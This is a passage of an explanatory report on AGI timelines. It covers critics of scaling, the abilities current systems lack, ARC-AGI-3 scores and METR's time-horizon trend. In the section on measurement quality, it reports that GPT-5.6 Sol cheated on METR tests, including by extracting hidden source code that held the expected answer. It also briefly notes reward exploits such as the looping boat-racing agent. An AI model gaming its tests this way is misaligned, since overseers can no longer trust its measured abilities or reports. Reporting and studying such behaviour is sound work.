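Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and only about 62 hours of robot data. The model then used a robot arm to pick up and place objects it had never seen, with success rates of 65% to 80%. AMI Labs has since raised $1.03 billion. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers that researchers around LeCun released in late May support the theory behind JEPA but show that current models remain brittle.

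Other companies build world models that generate scenes a user can explore. Google's Genie 3 can keep such a scene going for a few minutes, but users can do little in it beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are about where language models were with GPT-2. Improving them will take a lot more data, which is why companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads. If world models succeed, scaling will probably be a major reason.

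LeCun's objection is serious if AGI has to include physical work, as HLMI does. But a system that had learned only from text and office software could meet LEAP's definition without being able to drive.

### Marcus: combining neural networks with symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, argues that they do not reliably apply a rule outside the range of their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. A person would have worked out the rule "copy the number" from a few examples. Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, in which a rule about *x* works for every value of *x*.

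Mathematics is a good test of this view because a proof must hold for every case. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems that combined neural networks with formal reasoning software reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a separate symbolic component was not needed at that level.

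Marcus sees the same period as a success for his side. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points out that leading models do better when they can write and run computer programs, and that running a program is a symbolic process. He is right, but if that is enough to count as neurosymbolic AI, every coding agent already qualifies. Companies have then already made the discovery he was asking for, and the need for it is no reason to expect a delay. It would be a reason only if AGI needed symbols inside the network itself, which the mathematical results of 2026 make less likely.

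The AAAI survey has a similar ambiguity. Although 61.8% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, only 23.7% said a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The phrase "50% symbolic" is hard to interpret for a language model that spends half its time running programs.

The survey's reasoning chapter raises a narrower concern about reliability. Formal reasoning guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, while a language model's reasoning is only plausible, and the chapter calls for guarantees for agents that work unsupervised. A company can add formal checks around a language model without replacing it, at least where someone can state exactly what a correct answer is.

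Some newer companies want to go further than Marcus's examples. Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has holes. He thinks such models can only recombine what they have learned, and wants to connect them to a graph of concepts that can grow after training. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two people at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show that the new system can invent something a language model cannot.

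### Sutton: learning from experience

Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is a critic of scaling whom its defenders like to quote. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton disagrees with the many people who read this as an argument for ever larger language models, because these models get most of what they know from text that people wrote.

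In an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton said that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that it has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens after it responds can show it that it was wrong. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, and Sutton thinks intelligence comes from doing this throughout life. The AAAI chapter on robotics similarly argues that watching video cannot teach a system how to act, but it says that a physical body is not strictly necessary for learning cause and effect.

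Sutton's description fits pretraining well but is less accurate for reinforcement learning, in which a model does learn from the results of its own attempts. The largest recent gains in programming and mathematics came from this kind of training, which supports Sutton's view of how learning works. But the companies applied reinforcement learning to models already pretrained on internet text, which he considers the wrong place to start.

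Richard Sutton's research has mostly produced results about learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard neural networks on thousands of image tasks, one after another. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a single-layer network. The researchers largely solved this by continually resetting a small share of the least useful units. Nobody has shown that this would let a large language model learn on the job for months.

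David Silver, Sutton's former student, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026 and is now trying to build a superintelligence that learns without human data. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. The best evidence for his approach is still AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program.

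Chess has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and most jobs have none of these. Rewards are also easy to get wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that pretraining on human writing also helps with this problem, because it gives models a rough version of human values before they are trained on rewards.

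### Is there a proof that learning from data cannot work?

LeCun, Marcus and Sutton think some kind of machine could learn to be as capable as a person. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method of learning from data can produce such a machine in practice. They published their proof mainly to warn psychologists against treating AI systems as models of the human mind.

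The proof concerns a learner that receives examples of situations, each paired with behaviour that a person might show. The learner has to find a program, below a certain size, that picks suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than chance would. The argument then has three steps:

1. Suppose that a fast method exists which can always do this.
2. Somebody could use it to solve a different problem: deciding whether a small program fits a set of data perfectly or no program does better than chance. They would run the method on the data and check whether the program it found beat chance on new examples.
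3. That second problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to thousands of notoriously difficult problems in scheduling, logic and other fields. Almost all computer scientists believe no such solution exists, so the fast learning method cannot exist either.

For example, if the time needed doubled with every extra unit of input, a problem with 100 units would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, and faster chips would barely help.

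The proof's weak point is the word "always", because a developer's method only has to work on human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* identifies this gap and two obstacles to repairing the proof. First, someone would have to define "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Second, they would have to account for a learner's inductive biases, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. A learner whose preferences suit human behaviour could succeed quickly even if it failed on most other data.

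In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar result, that training a neural network with just three nodes is NP-complete and therefore also intractable in the worst case. Developers can now train networks with many billions of adjustable values because their data is nothing like the worst case. Language models already predict what people will write far better than chance, so human behaviour is probably not the worst case either. The proof shows that no learning method works on everything, and human learning doesn't either.

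### Sutskever: back to an age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, makes the more modest claim that another hundredfold increase in scale would make some difference but probably wouldn't transform what models can do. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by spending more money. But the internet holds a limited amount of training data, and he said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

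Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He thinks the second will have the better career, and that current models resemble the first to an even greater degree. This would explain why models do well on tests but have had less effect on the economy than one would expect from their scores.

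Progress in 2026 does not settle whether he is right. He had predicted that existing methods would keep improving for a while and then stall, so the new theorems are compatible with his view. The theorems also came largely from an area where models can practise as much as the first student. His view would be weaker if models became good at jobs for which companies had never built practice tasks.

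Leading companies are preparing for the possibility that he is right. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs, and Google DeepMind is building world models alongside its language models. Yet most leading researchers expect more data and computing power to keep improving models in the near future, according to Transformer, which found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

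Although Sutskever expects a return to research, he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then to become superhuman, was only five to 20 years away (about 2030 to 2045).

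## Which human abilities do current systems lack?

Sutskever's complaint that models learn less well than people covers several weaknesses, and AI made very uneven progress on them in 2026. Leading models' scores on the best-known test of coping with unfamiliar situations rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months. But models still don't learn on the job as an employee does, and they need far more data than a person to learn most new skills.

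### Learning on the job

When developers release a language model, they stop adjusting its numerical parameters. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but it loses that information when the session ends. With continual learning, it would keep what it had learned.

In June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that an AI that can't learn on the job can't replace an employee. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They did a passable job of many tasks, but he couldn't teach them his preferences over time. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. Nobody would learn to play, he argued, if each student had only written notes on what the previous one did wrong.

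One workaround is a longer context window. Some models accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750,000 words. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, the window would hold about nine working weeks of language. An agent fills it much faster because its reasoning and the output of its tools also take up space.

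Agents can also keep written notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays puzzle games without knowing the rules. It tests a guess with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can reread. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard without training on the games it was playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the same contest's prize for best paper with a related idea, which was to let a model use code to search a complete record of what it had seen and done.

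Notes work well for rules that can be put into words. But a person can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes, while a job can last for years, and experienced employees know a great deal that they would struggle to write down.

The alternative is to keep training the model on its own experience. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own training examples about it and trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without rereading it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned from more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The weights of leading language models still stay fixed after training, according to the publication Transformer. Progress in 2026 came mainly from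 engineering better memory outside the model. Lasting learning inside the model probably needs a new training method.

### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or practice. AGI would need it for work that offers few examples, such as repairing a rare machine, and for work that keeps changing. Simple comparisons make AI look extremely inefficient:

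| Skill | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | Over 200 million miles for Waymo, plus billions in simulation |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Well under a year to become competitive | 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of playing itself, for DeepMind's AlphaStar |

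Patel puts the gap in language at close to a millionfold. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), which gives the StarCraft figures, argues that most such comparisons are unfair. People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours because they have already spent almost two decades learning how objects move. The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects so that players could not use their prior knowledge, they took more than 20 minutes.

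Trained models can also learn quickly. A leading model can often use a new notation after seeing one example. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns a model of a game as it plays and uses that model to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, it scored above the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games, though it did badly at games that require a lot of exploration before any reward.

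Patel doesn't think evolution explains the gap. Human genes can't contain the equivalent of a trained model, he argues, because the genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes. He also doesn't think the size of the brain explains it, and the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models supports him:

loss = L<sub>min</sub> + A / N<sup>0.34</sup> + B / D<sup>0.28</sup>

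Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The model would then need 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still tiny compared with the gap he is trying to explain. The formula describes transformers, so size could matter more in some other design.

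The fairest comparison would give a person and a machine the same experience. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the essay criticises, points out in a reply that nobody can give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, but sees a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Both accept that the gap is partly real, but they disagree about whether closing it will take methods very different from today's.

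The gap in sample efficiency may not matter much for common tasks. Patel points out that a company can train a model inefficiently once and spread the cost over billions of uses, which nobody can do with a human trainee. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, because developers have mostly given them more and better data. Some new methods do help. In a 2025 experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a program to write new documents related to existing ones. Adding these to the training data gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but writing them took extra computing power.

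### Coping with the unfamiliar

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, so a test of it has to give the AI something new to learn. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released such a test. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

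The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)<sup>2</sup>

An AI that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

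The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that many more people finished most of the games. The human figure for each level is the median among those who completed it, so a score of 100% is a higher standard than an average person's performance.

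No leading model scored more than 0.5% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score in September, and Faisal gives the scores for December:

| Date in 2026 | Model | What it keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Visible notes | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Visible notes | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Visible notes | 62.7% |
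| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its full reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Visible notes | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Visible notes | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Its full reasoning | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each one they finished.

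Better memory explains much of the improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to how the official test program handled memory. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, the program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one sixth as much output.

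The models themselves also improved. The best score with only visible notes rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Developers made all these gains without switching from language models to a new paradigm.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend more on perception than on planning, since a model receives the picture as a grid of numbers and must work out which of them form an object. The foundation's paper answers that Claude Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough, because a hand-made strategy program raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. But the model still scored 0% on another game with the same program, so perception may have been the obstacle there. The scoring rule also penalises exploratory moves heavily but ignores how long the AI thinks between moves, which favours systems with a lot of computing power.

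People can also inflate a score by preparing a system for the test. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running it inside a more elaborate agent system. Developers may also train models on similar puzzles, and ARC Prize thinks this happened with its two earlier tests. For example, Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code. GPT-6 Astra's scores are better evidence of general ability because they come from private games and ARC Prize's own test programs, though practice on similar games may still have helped.

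ARC Prize doesn't claim GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In November, Patel still named how quickly people master new video games as one of their main advantages over AI. The two views are compatible if he means ordinary commercial games, which are much larger and often require quick reactions. Faisal says ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

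### Reliability over long tasks

Many jobs consist of projects that take weeks, so AGI would have to work for a long time without ruining the result. If any mistake would ruin it, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of completing 100 independent steps and a 0.7% chance of completing 500.

Researchers often measure reliability by the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. The horizon depends heavily on the rate they require. If failures occur at a constant rate, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks can complete 99% of tasks only when the tasks take less than nine minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability would find the agent much less useful than its ten-hour horizon suggests.

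This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that corrects its own errors. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the chance is 99%.

The steps in a real task are not independent. Suppose an agent attempts 100-step tasks, half of them easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average error rate is 1%, but the agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall.

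Current models can work on a task for a long time when they can see the effects of their actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which takes a person many hours. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra was still keeping precise notes on its position at frame 708. But a player can recover from most mistakes in these games, whereas an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong customer can't take it back. Agents also need a way to notice errors. A programming agent can run tests, but there is no similar check for a bad business plan. Transformer reports that language models are improving at long tasks but often remain unreliable.

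Both scaling and new methods have helped models catch their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that succeed, including those in which the model corrected itself, and more test-time compute gives the model more chances to check its work.

### Work without clear right answers

Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor is about a different weakness. According to Transformer, models still struggle to learn from ambiguous results, which people do all the time. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can check whether a video has the right length or whether a cut falls in the middle of a word, but not whether the result is funny. Audience figures give only a vague signal, because if viewers stop watching after five minutes, any of a hundred cuts could be the reason.

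Useful examples are also scarce. The internet is full of finished videos, but editors rarely publish the raw footage or rejected versions, so the training data usually shows what an editor chose without the alternatives.

AI companies get around this by paying experts to produce examples and write rubrics, lists of criteria that another model can use to grade an answer. One criterion for a legal memo might be that it mentions every debt the buyer would take on. Patel reports that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that data companies advertise for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. This lets companies apply existing training methods to new kinds of work, but only one skill at a time. A model may also learn to meet the rubric's criteria with work that doesn't satisfy the client.

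Researchers usually measure this ability by asking professionals to compare an AI's work with a person's, without telling them which is which. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, has done this for 44 occupations since 2025. These comparisons mostly judge a single piece of work produced from complete instructions. But a video editor also has to find out over several months what the client likes, which takes continual learning as well as taste.

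### Physical skill

HLMI and Metaculus's harder question both require physical skill, but LEAP's definition of AGI does not. Researchers measure this skill by how often a robot succeeds with unfamiliar objects, how fast it works and how long it can go without help.

Patel notes that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. Existing machines could therefore do much more useful work than they currently do under AI control. He blames poor sample efficiency, because robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks even though companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. But remote control only shows that the hardware is good enough for the tasks operators can do with it. Trades such as plumbing may also require better hands and a better sense of touch.

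Robots do well at some tasks they have practised. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published results for π*0.6, a system that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Learning from its own attempts more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks. This progress came largely from applying reinforcement learning to robots, along with more data.

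Speed is still a problem: the laundry-folding at roughly human speed that Erdil described to Patel is a forecast for the end of 2027.

Robots might need less robot data if they could learn mostly from video. V-JEPA 2 learned this way, with only about 62 hours of robot data. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a similar result in the video game Minecraft. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised inside the simulation and then found diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of steps. In a related test, it learned most of what the controls do when only 100 of those hours included the players' keyboard and mouse actions. The physical world is far more varied than Minecraft, so robots may not benefit as much.

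A robot's onboard computer also limits what it can do. Tesla's current cars have 16 gigabytes of memory for their driving system, while companies typically run a leading language model on about 1,100 gigabytes. A robot could send difficult planning problems to a data centre, but it can't wait for a reply when it needs to regain its balance.

### Do these gaps make AGI by 2032 almost impossible?

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that current systems lack the ability to learn quickly from little data. Bouchard considers this ability essential to general intelligence and thinks a large stock of slowly acquired skills is no substitute. Many skills have no large collection of examples to learn from. Psychotherapy sessions, for instance, are private. Circumstances also change. StarCraft professionals could study AlphaStar and learn to exploit its weaknesses, but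 AlphaStar couldn't adapt to them. For these reasons, Bouchard in late 2025 put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 significantly below 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000.

Bouchard also doubted that scaling could help. One reason was Ord's calculation that repeating the increase companies had already made in reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Another was that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field.

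The theorems that AI proved in 2026 refute the claim about new ideas. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's private games in fewer moves than people needed, which weakens the claim that AI can't adapt to anything new without huge amounts of data. Ord's figure applies to the methods of 2025, and companies have since made large gains partly by changing how they train and run their models. Bouchard's point about private data still stands. So does the point about AlphaStar, because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules, while a human opponent keeps looking for new weaknesses. Models that can't learn permanently from experience would be at a disadvantage in any job with competitors who do this.

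These are good reasons to doubt that AGI is close, but they don't justify odds of 1 in 10,000. Hassabis thinks there is about a 50% chance that no big idea is missing. A forecaster who gave that possibility only a 2% chance, and AGI by 2032 a 10% chance if it were true, would still get overall odds of at least 1 in 500.

Assuming that AGI needs new discoveries is not enough to justify Bouchard's estimate. If discoveries came at random, only once every ten years on average, the chance of at least five in the six years to the end of 2032 would be about 1 in 2,500, and the chance of at least six about 1 in 26,000. To defend the estimate, Bouchard would have to be almost certain that AGI needs at least six separate discoveries and that they will come no faster than this. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects automated AI research to quickly remove weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency.

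## What do the trends in AI capability show?

AI has improved very quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check, and even faster since 2024. If the best-known trend continued, agents would complete month-long software projects fairly reliably by 2028 or 2029. Researchers know much less about progress on work that takes judgement. AI companies also can't keep increasing their computing power at the current rate for long after 2030.

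### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is in agents' time horizons, the lengths of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures them:

1. METR hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
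2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR plots the agent's success rate against task length and fits a curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

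In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that amounts to this:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the success rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, h was about 12 hours. A β of 0.6 roughly matches its results and gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours.

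Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. Its chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

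### How fast the horizon is growing

METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

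| Period | Time for the 50% horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Doubling-time estimates for short periods are unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used METR's older set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. By January, METR's own estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. All of these estimates show faster growth than the long-run trend, but by different amounts.

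GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of more than five hours in November 2025. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### From three hours to a working month

To predict a date from the trend, a forecaster has to choose a starting point, a doubling time and a horizon that would count as AGI. Suppose the best agents in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and AGI requires an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The horizon then has to grow 54-fold, which takes about 5.75 doublings.

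| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21 months | January 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 26 months | June 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | August 2029 |

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 50% success is a working week. If that rate were enough, two more doublings, at 3.6 months each, would extend the horizon to a month by spring 2027. Most employers would want a success rate above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

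The working month is a guess, and it would be equally reasonable to require AGI to handle projects of a working year, about 2,000 hours. That adds 3.6 doublings, which take 16 months at the 4.5-month rate and 25 months at the 7-month rate. So a twelvefold error in the required project length would move the date by only a year or two. The error would be more serious if handling this kind of task at any length weren't enough for AGI, for example because agents still forgot each project when it ended.

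### Are the measurements good enough?

METR's tasks were too short for the models of 2026. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. None was longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

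With so few long tasks, small choices change the horizon estimate a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Despite that uncertainty, Cotra thought by March that her January forecast for all of 2026 already looked too low. When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate of the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model was just very good at a handful of them.

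The curve can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When METR replaced all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on short tasks allowed a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

Some models cheat on tests by exploiting flaws in them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated such attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

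These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length could change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

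A different objection is that hours are a poor unit of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 26 AIs, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was easier than it looked. But above 30 minutes, difficulty again rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, and the horizon has grown quickly in that range too. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

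### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier events and end in a result that a program can mark. METR also times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests marked it.

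The November update includes some work that takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

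Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon is far shorter on real work. Naam compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates that the best models of early September had a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks and about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks.

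Part of this gap may arise because Naam converted scores on another index into horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Employees also sometimes assign vague or impossible tasks, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to these. If 15% of tasks were impossible regardless of length, an agent could succeed at most 85% of the time. With a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be ten times shorter than without the impossible tasks.

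That could explain much of a 33-fold gap. But a constant share of impossible tasks shortens every horizon by the same factor, so it wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference in growth lasts, dates based on METR's trend are much too early for ordinary jobs.

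### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more kinds of test than METR's horizon does. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score near zero and strong ones eventually score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who took different exams. The index has no natural unit, so a ten-point rise may not mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

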